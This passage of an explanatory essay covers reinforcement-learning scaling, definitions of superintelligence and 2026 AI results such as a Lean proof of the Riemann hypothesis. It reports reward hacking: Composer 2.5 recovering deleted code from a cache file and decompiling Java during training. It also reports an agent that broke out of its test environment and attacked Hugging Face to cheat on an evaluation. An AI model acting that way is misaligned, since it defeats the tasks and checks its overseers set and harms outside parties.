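Making tasks in bulk also creates loopholes. On one task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the code the team had deleted. On another, it took apart compiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. The team caught both with monitoring agents, but a model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding such shortcuts. If developers miss too many, extra training makes the model better at cheating instead of programming.

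Outside programming, people do more of the work. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments. A copy of a website for agents to practise on often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Expert work costs more. Doctors, lawyers and accountants design tasks, write model answers and set out how to grade attempts, and Kourabi and Patel believe Surge, one supplier of such experts, earns close to $1 billion a year.

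The supply of tasks limits training in some subjects much more than in others. Programming has automatic checks and a huge stock of existing code, so developers can probably keep producing harder tasks for some time. In medicine or law, every new task may need an expert to write it and a judge that the model can't fool. Epoch AI observes that much of the effort since o3 has gone into bringing reinforcement learning to new subjects rather than pushing mathematics and programming as far as possible. This suggests that companies see more value in breadth. Training in many subjects is still at an early stage.

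### Chips and time

The supply of chips limits spending. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can still expand quickly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of them, further growth at that pace would need "an economic transformation". Growth from taking a larger share is limited, since a company with a tenth of the world's AI chips can get a one-time increase of at most tenfold by taking the rest.

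Cursor is training its next model on Colossus 2, a cluster with the equivalent of a million H100 chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses about 5% to 20% of chips' capacity. On that assumption, a 100-day run on the whole cluster would do between $4 \times 10^{26}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP in total. If reinforcement learning accounted for half of that, the cluster could provide roughly 9 to 35 times as much. The biggest clusters of 2026 therefore leave room for a substantial increase over a model like that, but far less than another millionfold.

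Training time can limit scaling before the supply of chips does. A model has to finish an attempt before it can learn from it, and it writes each attempt one token at a time. For R1-Zero, Erdil assumed 4,000 tokens per attempt at 50 tokens a second, so 8,000 steps would take about a week of writing. Programming agents now write more than 100,000 tokens per attempt. At the same speed, each step would take over half an hour, and R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take eight months.

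Developers can get around this by making more attempts at once and taking fewer training steps, or by using faster chips. Khatri and colleagues got better results for the same compute with a system that keeps writing new attempts while it updates the model, so fewer chips sit idle waiting for the slowest attempt. The attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and results were best when that version could be up to eight training steps behind. But if a task takes an agent a week, the first reward still comes after a week.

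### How immature the methods are

The case that reasoning is early is strongest for its methods. Khatri and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the way people scale reinforcement learning "remains more art than science". *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open family of models, explains that the team had to run each stage of later training several times to find good settings for a given base model, because the theory is less developed than for pre-training. Pre-training still took most of the team's chip time.

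Researchers are also still working out which basic algorithm to use. PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, trains a second network called a critic to estimate how well an attempt is going. The critic can make each attempt more informative, but it takes extra compute and its estimates may be wrong. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two algorithms in more than 1,200 training runs, on tasks ranging from controlling simulated machines to using a computer terminal.

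A basic comparison of two training methods, PPO and GRPO, was still new in November 2026. PPO generally did better when each training step used few attempts. GRPO caught up as the number grew, but it needed more attempts on longer and more complicated tasks. With a large compute budget, GRPO could match PPO using less compute. A small laboratory and a large company should therefore choose differently, and a company that moves from short mathematics problems to long programming jobs may have to choose again.

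Cursor has worked on a related problem. An attempt by Composer 2.5 can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with a single reward at the end. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and goes on to finish the job, the mistake hardly affects its reward, so ordinary training barely discourages it.

To address this, Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to pick the missing tool and more likely to pick a real one. The training program records these new probabilities, removes the hint, and adjusts the model towards them at that one point, so the model learns to act as if it had seen the hint. Cursor used this alongside the usual reward, for habits ranging from coding style to how the model talks to users. Cursor doesn't report how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from the technique.

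None of this shows how much better the methods can become, because crude methods may still prove hard to improve. But two years of work have already produced better methods in small experiments, and companies have a stronger reason to economise now that reinforcement learning is a large part of their costs.

### Better base models and longer work

Reinforcement learning can also achieve more when the base model improves. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing the pre-training loss of this commercial programming agent led to better performance after reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in chess. The loss curves from Kaplan and Pachocki were both still falling in late 2026, so Anthropic and OpenAI can expect further gains from better pre-training.

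Cursor's plans suggest the same thing. After putting most of its compute into further training of Moonshot's model, it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Cursor would have less reason to pay for a new model if reinforcement learning on Moonshot's still offered easy gains, though it may simply want to stop depending on a rival.

Agents might also improve by working for longer than they ever did in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between a model that improves with more thinking only up to the longest length it used in training, say 100,000 tokens, and a model with the same training that keeps improving at a million tokens. He calls the second case "compute extrapolation". He reports that some models now do this, and thinks that AI companies are still learning how to bring it about.

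Compute extrapolation would ease the problem of slow rewards, because a developer could train an agent on tasks that take a few hours and rely on it to apply the same habits to a month of work. Tillman expects improvement from better handling of long histories and from teams of agents. Composer 1.5 already learns to handle long histories during reinforcement learning. When it runs out of space, it writes itself a summary and continues from there, repeating this several times on hard problems. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, with and without access to its earlier reasoning, show how much this can matter.

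Users would still pay for the extra work on every task, though at falling prices. Compute extrapolation may also fail on the jobs where it would be most useful. An agent that has practised only on tasks lasting hours has never been rewarded for avoiding mistakes that take weeks to do damage, such as a poor design that makes every later change harder.

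## What superintelligence means

Whether reasoning models could become superintelligent depends on how much they can still improve and on how superintelligence is defined. Definitions proposed since the 1960s vary widely, so a system could meet one and fall far short of another.

### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964). He described a machine that would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", including the cleverest. It would have to beat the best person at each activity, and since nobody is the best at everything, it would be more capable overall than any human who has ever lived. Good counted designing machines among these activities, so he expected such a machine to build better ones.

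The philosopher Nick Bostrom set nearly the same standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998): an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. "Practically" allows a few exceptions, which Good's "all" does not. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, one person still outperforms them at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

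In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relaxed the breadth condition to "many" very general areas of thinking and described three forms. A **speed superintelligence** does everything a human mind can do, but hundreds or thousands of times faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

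Only the quality form has to produce ideas that no human could reach. Bostrom also dropped wisdom as a requirement. He imagined a huge, well-coordinated body of experts that can invent almost anything but ignores a serious danger and destroys itself. That body would still be superintelligent in the collective sense.

### Later definitions

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, rates systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", meaning better than 100% of humans. Generality is either narrow or general. The paper defines superintelligence as superhuman performance in a general system.

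This definition requires no minimum margin over human experts. A system that beat the world's best chemist, lawyer and translator by one point each would qualify, as long as it did the same in almost every other field. The group expects a general system to have to pass a very high share of tasks, probably less than 100%, but hesitates to name a number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think breadth also comes in degrees and propose five levels.

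Good's "far surpass" has the opposite problem, because some tasks limit how well anyone can do. No machine can far surpass a careful person at noughts and crosses, because a careful person can always force a draw. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, solves this by requiring that in every cognitive domain a system be either better than all humans by a significant margin or impossible to improve on.

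*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, gives the most demanding recent definition. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so on virtually all tasks, and perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of work within a year. The 2010 limit matters because experts with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence themselves, which would defeat the comparison.

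Amodei set a much lower standard in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he wrote of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". If "almost all humans" means 99.9%, about 8 million people could still be better than the AI at any given thing. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's five-step scale of progress, which includes AI that does the "work of an organization". An AI could meet that description by running an average haulage company, without surpassing the best humans at anything.

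Some definitions also include independence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes superintelligence as surpassing humans in virtually all domains and potentially setting its own goals.

| Definition | Breadth | What it must beat | Margin | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | The cleverest person | Far | Not a condition |
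| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much smarter | Not a condition |
| Yudkowsky | All cognitive domains | All humans | Significant, or perfect play | Not a condition |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | All humans | Any | A separate scale |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Reliably better, about ten times faster | Not a condition |
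| *The economic alignment problem* | Virtually all domains | Human beings | Any | Can potentially set its own goals |

### Independence and reliability

"Acting without human direction" can mean two things. One is the ability to finish a long project alone, including planning it, noticing mistakes and judging when the result is good enough. People do all of this in their jobs, so a system that can't do it lacks the breadth superintelligence requires. The other is that a system chooses its own ultimate goals, or has permission to act on them. Superintelligence shouldn't require this, because a system that waited for an instruction before every project could still outthink everyone.

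Morris and colleagues usefully grade autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users decide how much to allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of human-level AI against explicit criteria, rates their definition highly for making the role of autonomy clear.

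Reliability gets less attention than it deserves. Suppose nine in ten of a system's legal briefs are better than any lawyer's, but one in ten cites an invented case. Its briefs might be the best in the world on average, but the chance that 20 in a row contain no invented case is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so a law firm would still need a lawyer to check every one. On Yudkowsky's scale, a system that beats all humans only most of the time is "weakly superhuman", which falls short of superintelligence.

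METR's time horizons can't establish superintelligence by themselves, because they require only a 50% success rate, and professionals are expected to succeed at more than half of their assignments.

### Human-level AI

Human-level AI, or AGI, is a lower standard than superintelligence, but people disagree about how much lower. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports a far stricter test by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten tasks, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, that an AI should do at least as well as the best experts.

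People can agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. A system that equalled the best expert in every field, but never did better, would be only human-level by Marcus's standard. Genewein and colleagues would place it above AGI, and they accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

The lower bar is also hard to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. A system that reaches the human median in every ability will also be far above it in its strongest ones, because current models already beat most people at many tasks.

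### The singularity

"Singularity" usually means AI-driven progress too fast to predict, so it refers to a process, whereas superintelligence is a level of ability. Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his 2014 book because people had used it in "many disparate senses".

There is also a mathematical sense. Let $x$ be the capability of AI, and compare two kinds of growth:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2$$

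The first is exponential, so $x$ always takes the same time to double. The second is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months, so $x$ would be infinite by then. No physical quantity can become infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect bottlenecks to slow growth long before that point. They add that people also use "singularity" for very rapid progress of any mathematical form.

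In either sense, a singularity could begin before any system is superintelligent. An AI that is excellent at AI research but useless at law, medicine and teaching might still speed up AI research enormously. Superintelligence could also come first. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a superintelligence might appear after decades of steady work and then improve only slowly.

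This complicates the argument over whether the singularity has begun, as Elon Musk and Sam Altman have said it has. According to Live Science, the neuroscientist Anil Seth replies that the singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". His condition concerns AI's abilities and effects, so it doesn't address the claim that AI progress has become self-reinforcing.

Seth's other objection does apply to a rate of change. Wherever you stand on an exponential curve, the future looks steep and the past looks flat. If capability doubles every year, the coming year always adds as much as all previous years together. So every year will feel like the turning point, and only measurements of the growth rate can show whether it is one.

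### Three hard cases

Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player. Morris and colleagues classify it as superhuman but narrow, and it lacks the breadth that every definition in the table requires. A system that linked 500 such programs, each the best in its own field, with software that chooses between them would be harder to classify. It would pass any test made up of those 500 fields but fail in the 501st. A human expert can learn an unfamiliar kind of work, which is why Morris and colleagues require a general system to learn new skills.

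Good noticed a small version of the problem in chess. A machine could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a memorised opening trap. He called this "a hollow victory", so he preferred chess with a shuffled starting position. A fair test of superintelligence similarly needs tasks the developers did not prepare for.

The second case is a thousand copies of a competent engineer, each working at 100 times human speed. In a year they do 100,000 engineer-years of work, as much as 10,000 engineers do in ten years. That is close to the size of the workforce that Genewein and colleagues imagine. But a large amount of competent work may not produce one brilliant idea. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office full of hack writers could produce a great novel. Identical copies also share the same blind spots.

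Greater speed and more copies also help in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner. When each step of a design depends on the one before, most of the thousand copies have to wait.

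The answer depends mostly on whether the copies can learn. If they have only an engineer's fixed skills, they can do only engineering, though very quickly. If each has a whole human mind, it could complete a seven-year medical training in 26 days, provided it could learn everything from books and simulations. The group could then become competent in every profession within a few years. It would be a speed superintelligence as defined in Bostrom's 2014 book, but it would not meet his 1998 definition of superintelligence, because no copy is smarter than the best humans.

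Good (1962) thought that with tight enough communication, whether the copies are one system or a thousand would be "a matter of definition". It is simpler to judge what the whole group produces and state how much time and computing it used.

The last system proves great theorems but misreads simple pictures. It fails Good's definition, since reading a picture is an intellectual activity. Under a definition that says "virtually all", whether it qualifies depends on how you count. Picture-reading looks like a minor exception on a list of a thousand skills, but radiologists, architects, surveyors and mechanics all rely on it, so the weakness would make the system worse than an ordinary professional in many fields. Counting whole jobs is fairer than counting skills, and by that count the system is not superintelligent.

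This would change if the system could pass each picture to another program that reads it correctly, because a weakness matters only if it remains when the system uses all its tools. It also matters whether the system lacks a camera or misreads the picture, since a system without a camera, like a blind mathematician, lacks information rather than intelligence.

### A checklist

To greatly exceed the best humans in virtually every domain of intellectual work, a system should meet six conditions:

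1. **A fixed system.** The test specifies the model, its tools, the number of copies and the budget, and no person helps along the way.
2. **Breadth.** The system does well in virtually every kind of intellectual work, counted by whole jobs, and can learn kinds that its developers did not prepare it for.
3. **Margin.** It beats the best people in each field by a wide margin, or performs perfectly where the task has a ceiling.
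4. **A fair comparison.** The human experts have enough time and their usual tools, but can't hand the task to a similar AI.
5. **Reliability.** It makes serious mistakes no more often than those experts do.
6. **Independence.** Given a goal, it can plan, correct and finish a long project without direction. It doesn't need goals of its own.

Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large organisations of experts. A system could meet all six conditions and still not do this.

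## Whether superintelligence has already arrived

Nobody has shown a superintelligent system, one that far surpasses the best people in virtually every field. The strongest evidence that superintelligence has arrived is that AI now proves theorems that the best mathematicians could not, but the systems that do this still misread simple pictures. Most company leaders who seem to announce superintelligence are talking about how fast AI is improving or what will come next.

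### What company leaders have claimed

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A week earlier, an agent built on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including this incident.

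*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Altman's use of "singularity" with that of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the word. Kurzweil meant an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technical progress. Altman means a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. Altman's definition is much easier to meet, because almost any new ability can count as a sign that the change has begun.

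Other leaders chose more cautious words. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential".

On November 22, two days after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying that "superintelligence is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Wang as saying that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". Wang wrote that the remaining obstacles are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (Express Tribune, 2026) describes the systems Wang had in mind as able to surpass top humans in science, problem-solving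 and technology. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang also imagined a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which people would struggle to control. Wang did not present it as something Meta had built. After a backlash, Wang added that "this path is not inevitable".

The best-known academic claim is only that AI has reached human-level intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence. In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for this "clear".

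| Who | Claim | Level of ability or rate of change? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | We are in the singularity | Rate | Now |
| Musk | We are in the singularity | Rate | Now |
| Musk | AI is superhuman "at many things" | Level, in some fields | Now |
| Hassabis | We are in its foothills | Rate | Beginning |
| Wang | Superintelligence is arriving | Level | Soon |
| Chen and colleagues | AI has human-level intelligence | Level, but a lower one | Now |

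None of these people says that an existing system greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field. Musk comes closest, but his phrase "many things" could also cover what a pocket calculator and a chess program can do. The case that superintelligence is already here therefore has to rest on what AI has done.

### Hundreds of open problems in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as covering a broad range of the subject. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them:

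- It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems.
- It solved special cases of another 27%, or about 100.
- For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.
- By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14.

Some counts are higher. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, gives 722 manuscripts, probably because some problems have more than one.

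The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, which were questions that mathematicians had left open. Ninety were on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through enough cases. Most of the others were general proofs.

The model also needed little help. OpenAI says that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues put the compute at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved. That is far less than a university would pay a mathematician over a career in which they might solve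 one of these problems.

One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, seem too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than the best known approximation would also be too hard in general. Aaronson's blog *Shtetl-Optimized* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. Moshkovitz found that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", but complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could follow it without help from AI.

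### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a given number. The hypothesis implies that for very large numbers, roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are right. Mathematicians could not prove this for 167 years.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. The account runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result, to November 16, so the main work took about six weeks.

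Alpöge supplied the direction. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had already proved a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His proof relies on repeated roots, which can be detected by differentiation. For example, $(x-3)^2$ has a double root at 3, so its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so mathematicians had no obvious way to adapt his proof to them. Alpöge was combining two ideas, one of them new, that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right place to try the same combination on the real problem.

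Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge. Its most surprising suggestion was to imitate repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. To study the primes up to $X$, it proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, which is a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge writes that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and mentions tens of similar moments.

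This account may give Claude too much credit, since Alpöge works for the company that makes it. But Alpöge also had an obvious personal reason to claim more of the credit.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

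1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. **The match.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement and not an easier one that resembles it.
4. **The logic.** Several checking programs, written in different languages by different people, accepted every step.

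A bug in a checker could still let a false proof through, and AI models have become good at finding such bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he wrote the checker con-leche for this reason, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. The volunteers also ran the checks on a plain export of the proof, so hidden code in the original files couldn't interfere. Mathematicians can therefore be very sure that the hypothesis is true, even though they will need much longer to understand why.

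### How much help the AI needed

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that current AI could not have found it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that Alpöge did not just type "Solve Riemann" and wait. He argues that if human-level AI had arrived, it would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it.

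Marcus is right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, and nobody has reported a fair test of whether Claude could have managed without it. But the October results count strongly against the broader claim that AI needs an expert to guide it through difficult mathematics. Most of them came from single prompts, and according to Häggström, they included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes the contrast between Alpöge's long, guided collaboration and OpenAI's single prompts. The best reading is that by autumn 2026 AI could solve many open problems alone, while the most famous one still took a human partner.

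Other critics argue that people still run the research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says we are "not yet in a post-human Singularity" because people set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. A superintelligence could let someone else choose the problem, as employees and hired experts often do, but if it needs someone else to find the approach, it lacks part of the ability in question.

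Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, replied to Altman that the agent that attacked Hugging Face had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. It was still trying to complete a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that AI has become an independent actor, but it has little bearing on superintelligence, which doesn't require a system to have its own goals.

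The evidence on independence is therefore mixed. AI can complete some very hard tasks without direction, but the October model typically worked for only about three hours on each result. Long projects are a harder test because a system must notice over weeks that its plan is failing and make a new one. A person was there to help during the six weeks of work on Riemann.

### How far ahead of people it is

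In proving theorems, the margin is enormous. Given the same 4,000 problems and three hours for each, the world's best mathematician would probably solve almost none, because the experts in each area had already tried and failed. The Riemann proof also draws on exceptionally broad knowledge. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

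Genewein and colleagues would require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is somewhat comparable, since generations of mathematicians had worked on it, though without coordination and mostly not full-time. But Claude and Alpöge proved it together, so the proof doesn't show how Claude alone would have compared with such a workforce.

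Marcus doubts that the proof is innovative. Two days after its release, he wrote that at 250,000 pages it was hardly elegant, and that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. This objection now looks weak. Alpöge's letter had already described new ideas, including the chain of theta lifts. Within a week of the release, Luke Sernau and collaborators had produced a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Moshkovitz, who had good reason to look for familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, found a construction unlike the ones her field uses.

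Saying that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought doesn't explain away the gap between AI and people either, because people still failed to solve it for 167 years. The proof did come sooner than expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that a group of expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026.

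Nor was it an isolated success. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For the grid

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. They look almost the same, but for large grids there are short recipes of additions and multiplications for the determinant, while Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent. Anthropic proved that for an $n \times n$ grid, the number of steps grows at least as fast as

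$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant $c$, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Two companies reached the same famous result within a day, which makes it hard to put the autumn's progress down to one gifted mathematician at one of them.

### Whether the ability spreads beyond mathematics

Marcus's best argument is that success in mathematics may not extend to other fields. A computer can check a proof, and Alpöge and Claude could build on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Williams similarly suggests that AI may be able to solve the toughest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

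Recent results have not weakened this argument much. Reasoning models learn best when a program can check their answers, so we should expect them to be unusually good at mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees the proof as a grave warning, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That includes much of software and AI research, but it leaves out a lot of intellectual work.

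In November, a physicist at OpenAI and Stanford posted an 83-page paper on a quantum theory of gravity, produced with GPT-6 Astra using about 400 million tokens. VentureBeat reports that physicists are still arguing about it. A proof checker could confirm that the paper's equations follow from its assumptions, but not that they describe the universe. Separately, GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work on a long-standing problem in particle physics after the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

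If we count whole jobs, we can't yet say that AI has far surpassed people even in mathematics, though it has at one part of the work. A mathematician also has to explain a proof so that others can use its ideas. Judging by Moshkovitz's complaints about skipped explanations and irrelevant citations, the October model was much worse at this than a good mathematician.

Marcus also compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison is a fair warning against inferring too much from one spectacular success. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, answers medical questions and drafts letters. Brute force is also a poor description, since blind search would never have found the right chain of theta lifts.

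Some people object that none of this is useful, which is an objection to the value of the work rather than to the intelligence behind it. Nobody would call Einstein unintelligent because general relativity had few uses in 1915. Marcus quotes the remark that solving Riemann "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas.

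Good required a superintelligence to have broad abilities in the 1960s, and Bostrom did so in 1998, long before language models could do arithmetic. Critics who demand breadth today are therefore not inventing a new test to avoid admitting defeat. Aaronson (2026) complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* about people who once said they would worry when AI solved major mathematical problems, and now wait for something else. His complaint does fit some critics. Häggström recalls that in 2024 Marcus criticised an OpenAI employee for suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis.

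### Questions that people find easy

An AI that far surpassed people in virtually every field should rarely fail at things that most people can do in a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve reading a chart, following an arrow or applying simple instructions to a string of letters.

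The researchers, who work at Google, arranged the questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times without tools. The main score is the chance that it would get all four questions right on four attempts each, so 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers one question correctly $c$ times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen attempts are all correct is

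$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

and the score for a group is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose a model makes a single mistake in the 24 answers to one group. Its accuracy is 96%, but one question has $c = 5$, which gives $5/15$, so its score for the group is only 33%.

| Model | One attempt at a question | 16 correct in a row | 16 correct in a row, vision questions |
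|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

The top five average 86% on the stricter measure. Across the 18 models in the study, 73% of wrong answers are errors in reading pictures, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects.

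Longer thinking does little to fix models' weakness on vision questions. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on mathematical and step-by-step questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Better reasoning can't recover visual information that a model missed, so part of the remaining weakness is in an area that the reasoning paradigm hasn't been good at improving.

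Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability and mostly fail to use it consistently. Their evidence is that the top models nearly always get at least one of the 16 answers in a group right. That is a very low bar, because a model can pass it while failing three of the group's four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors look more like a lack of ability on particular questions. Giving it four attempts at a question instead of one raises its chance of success only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so there are around 11 questions that it almost always gets wrong. A few of these may be faulty, but it apparently can't answer the rest.

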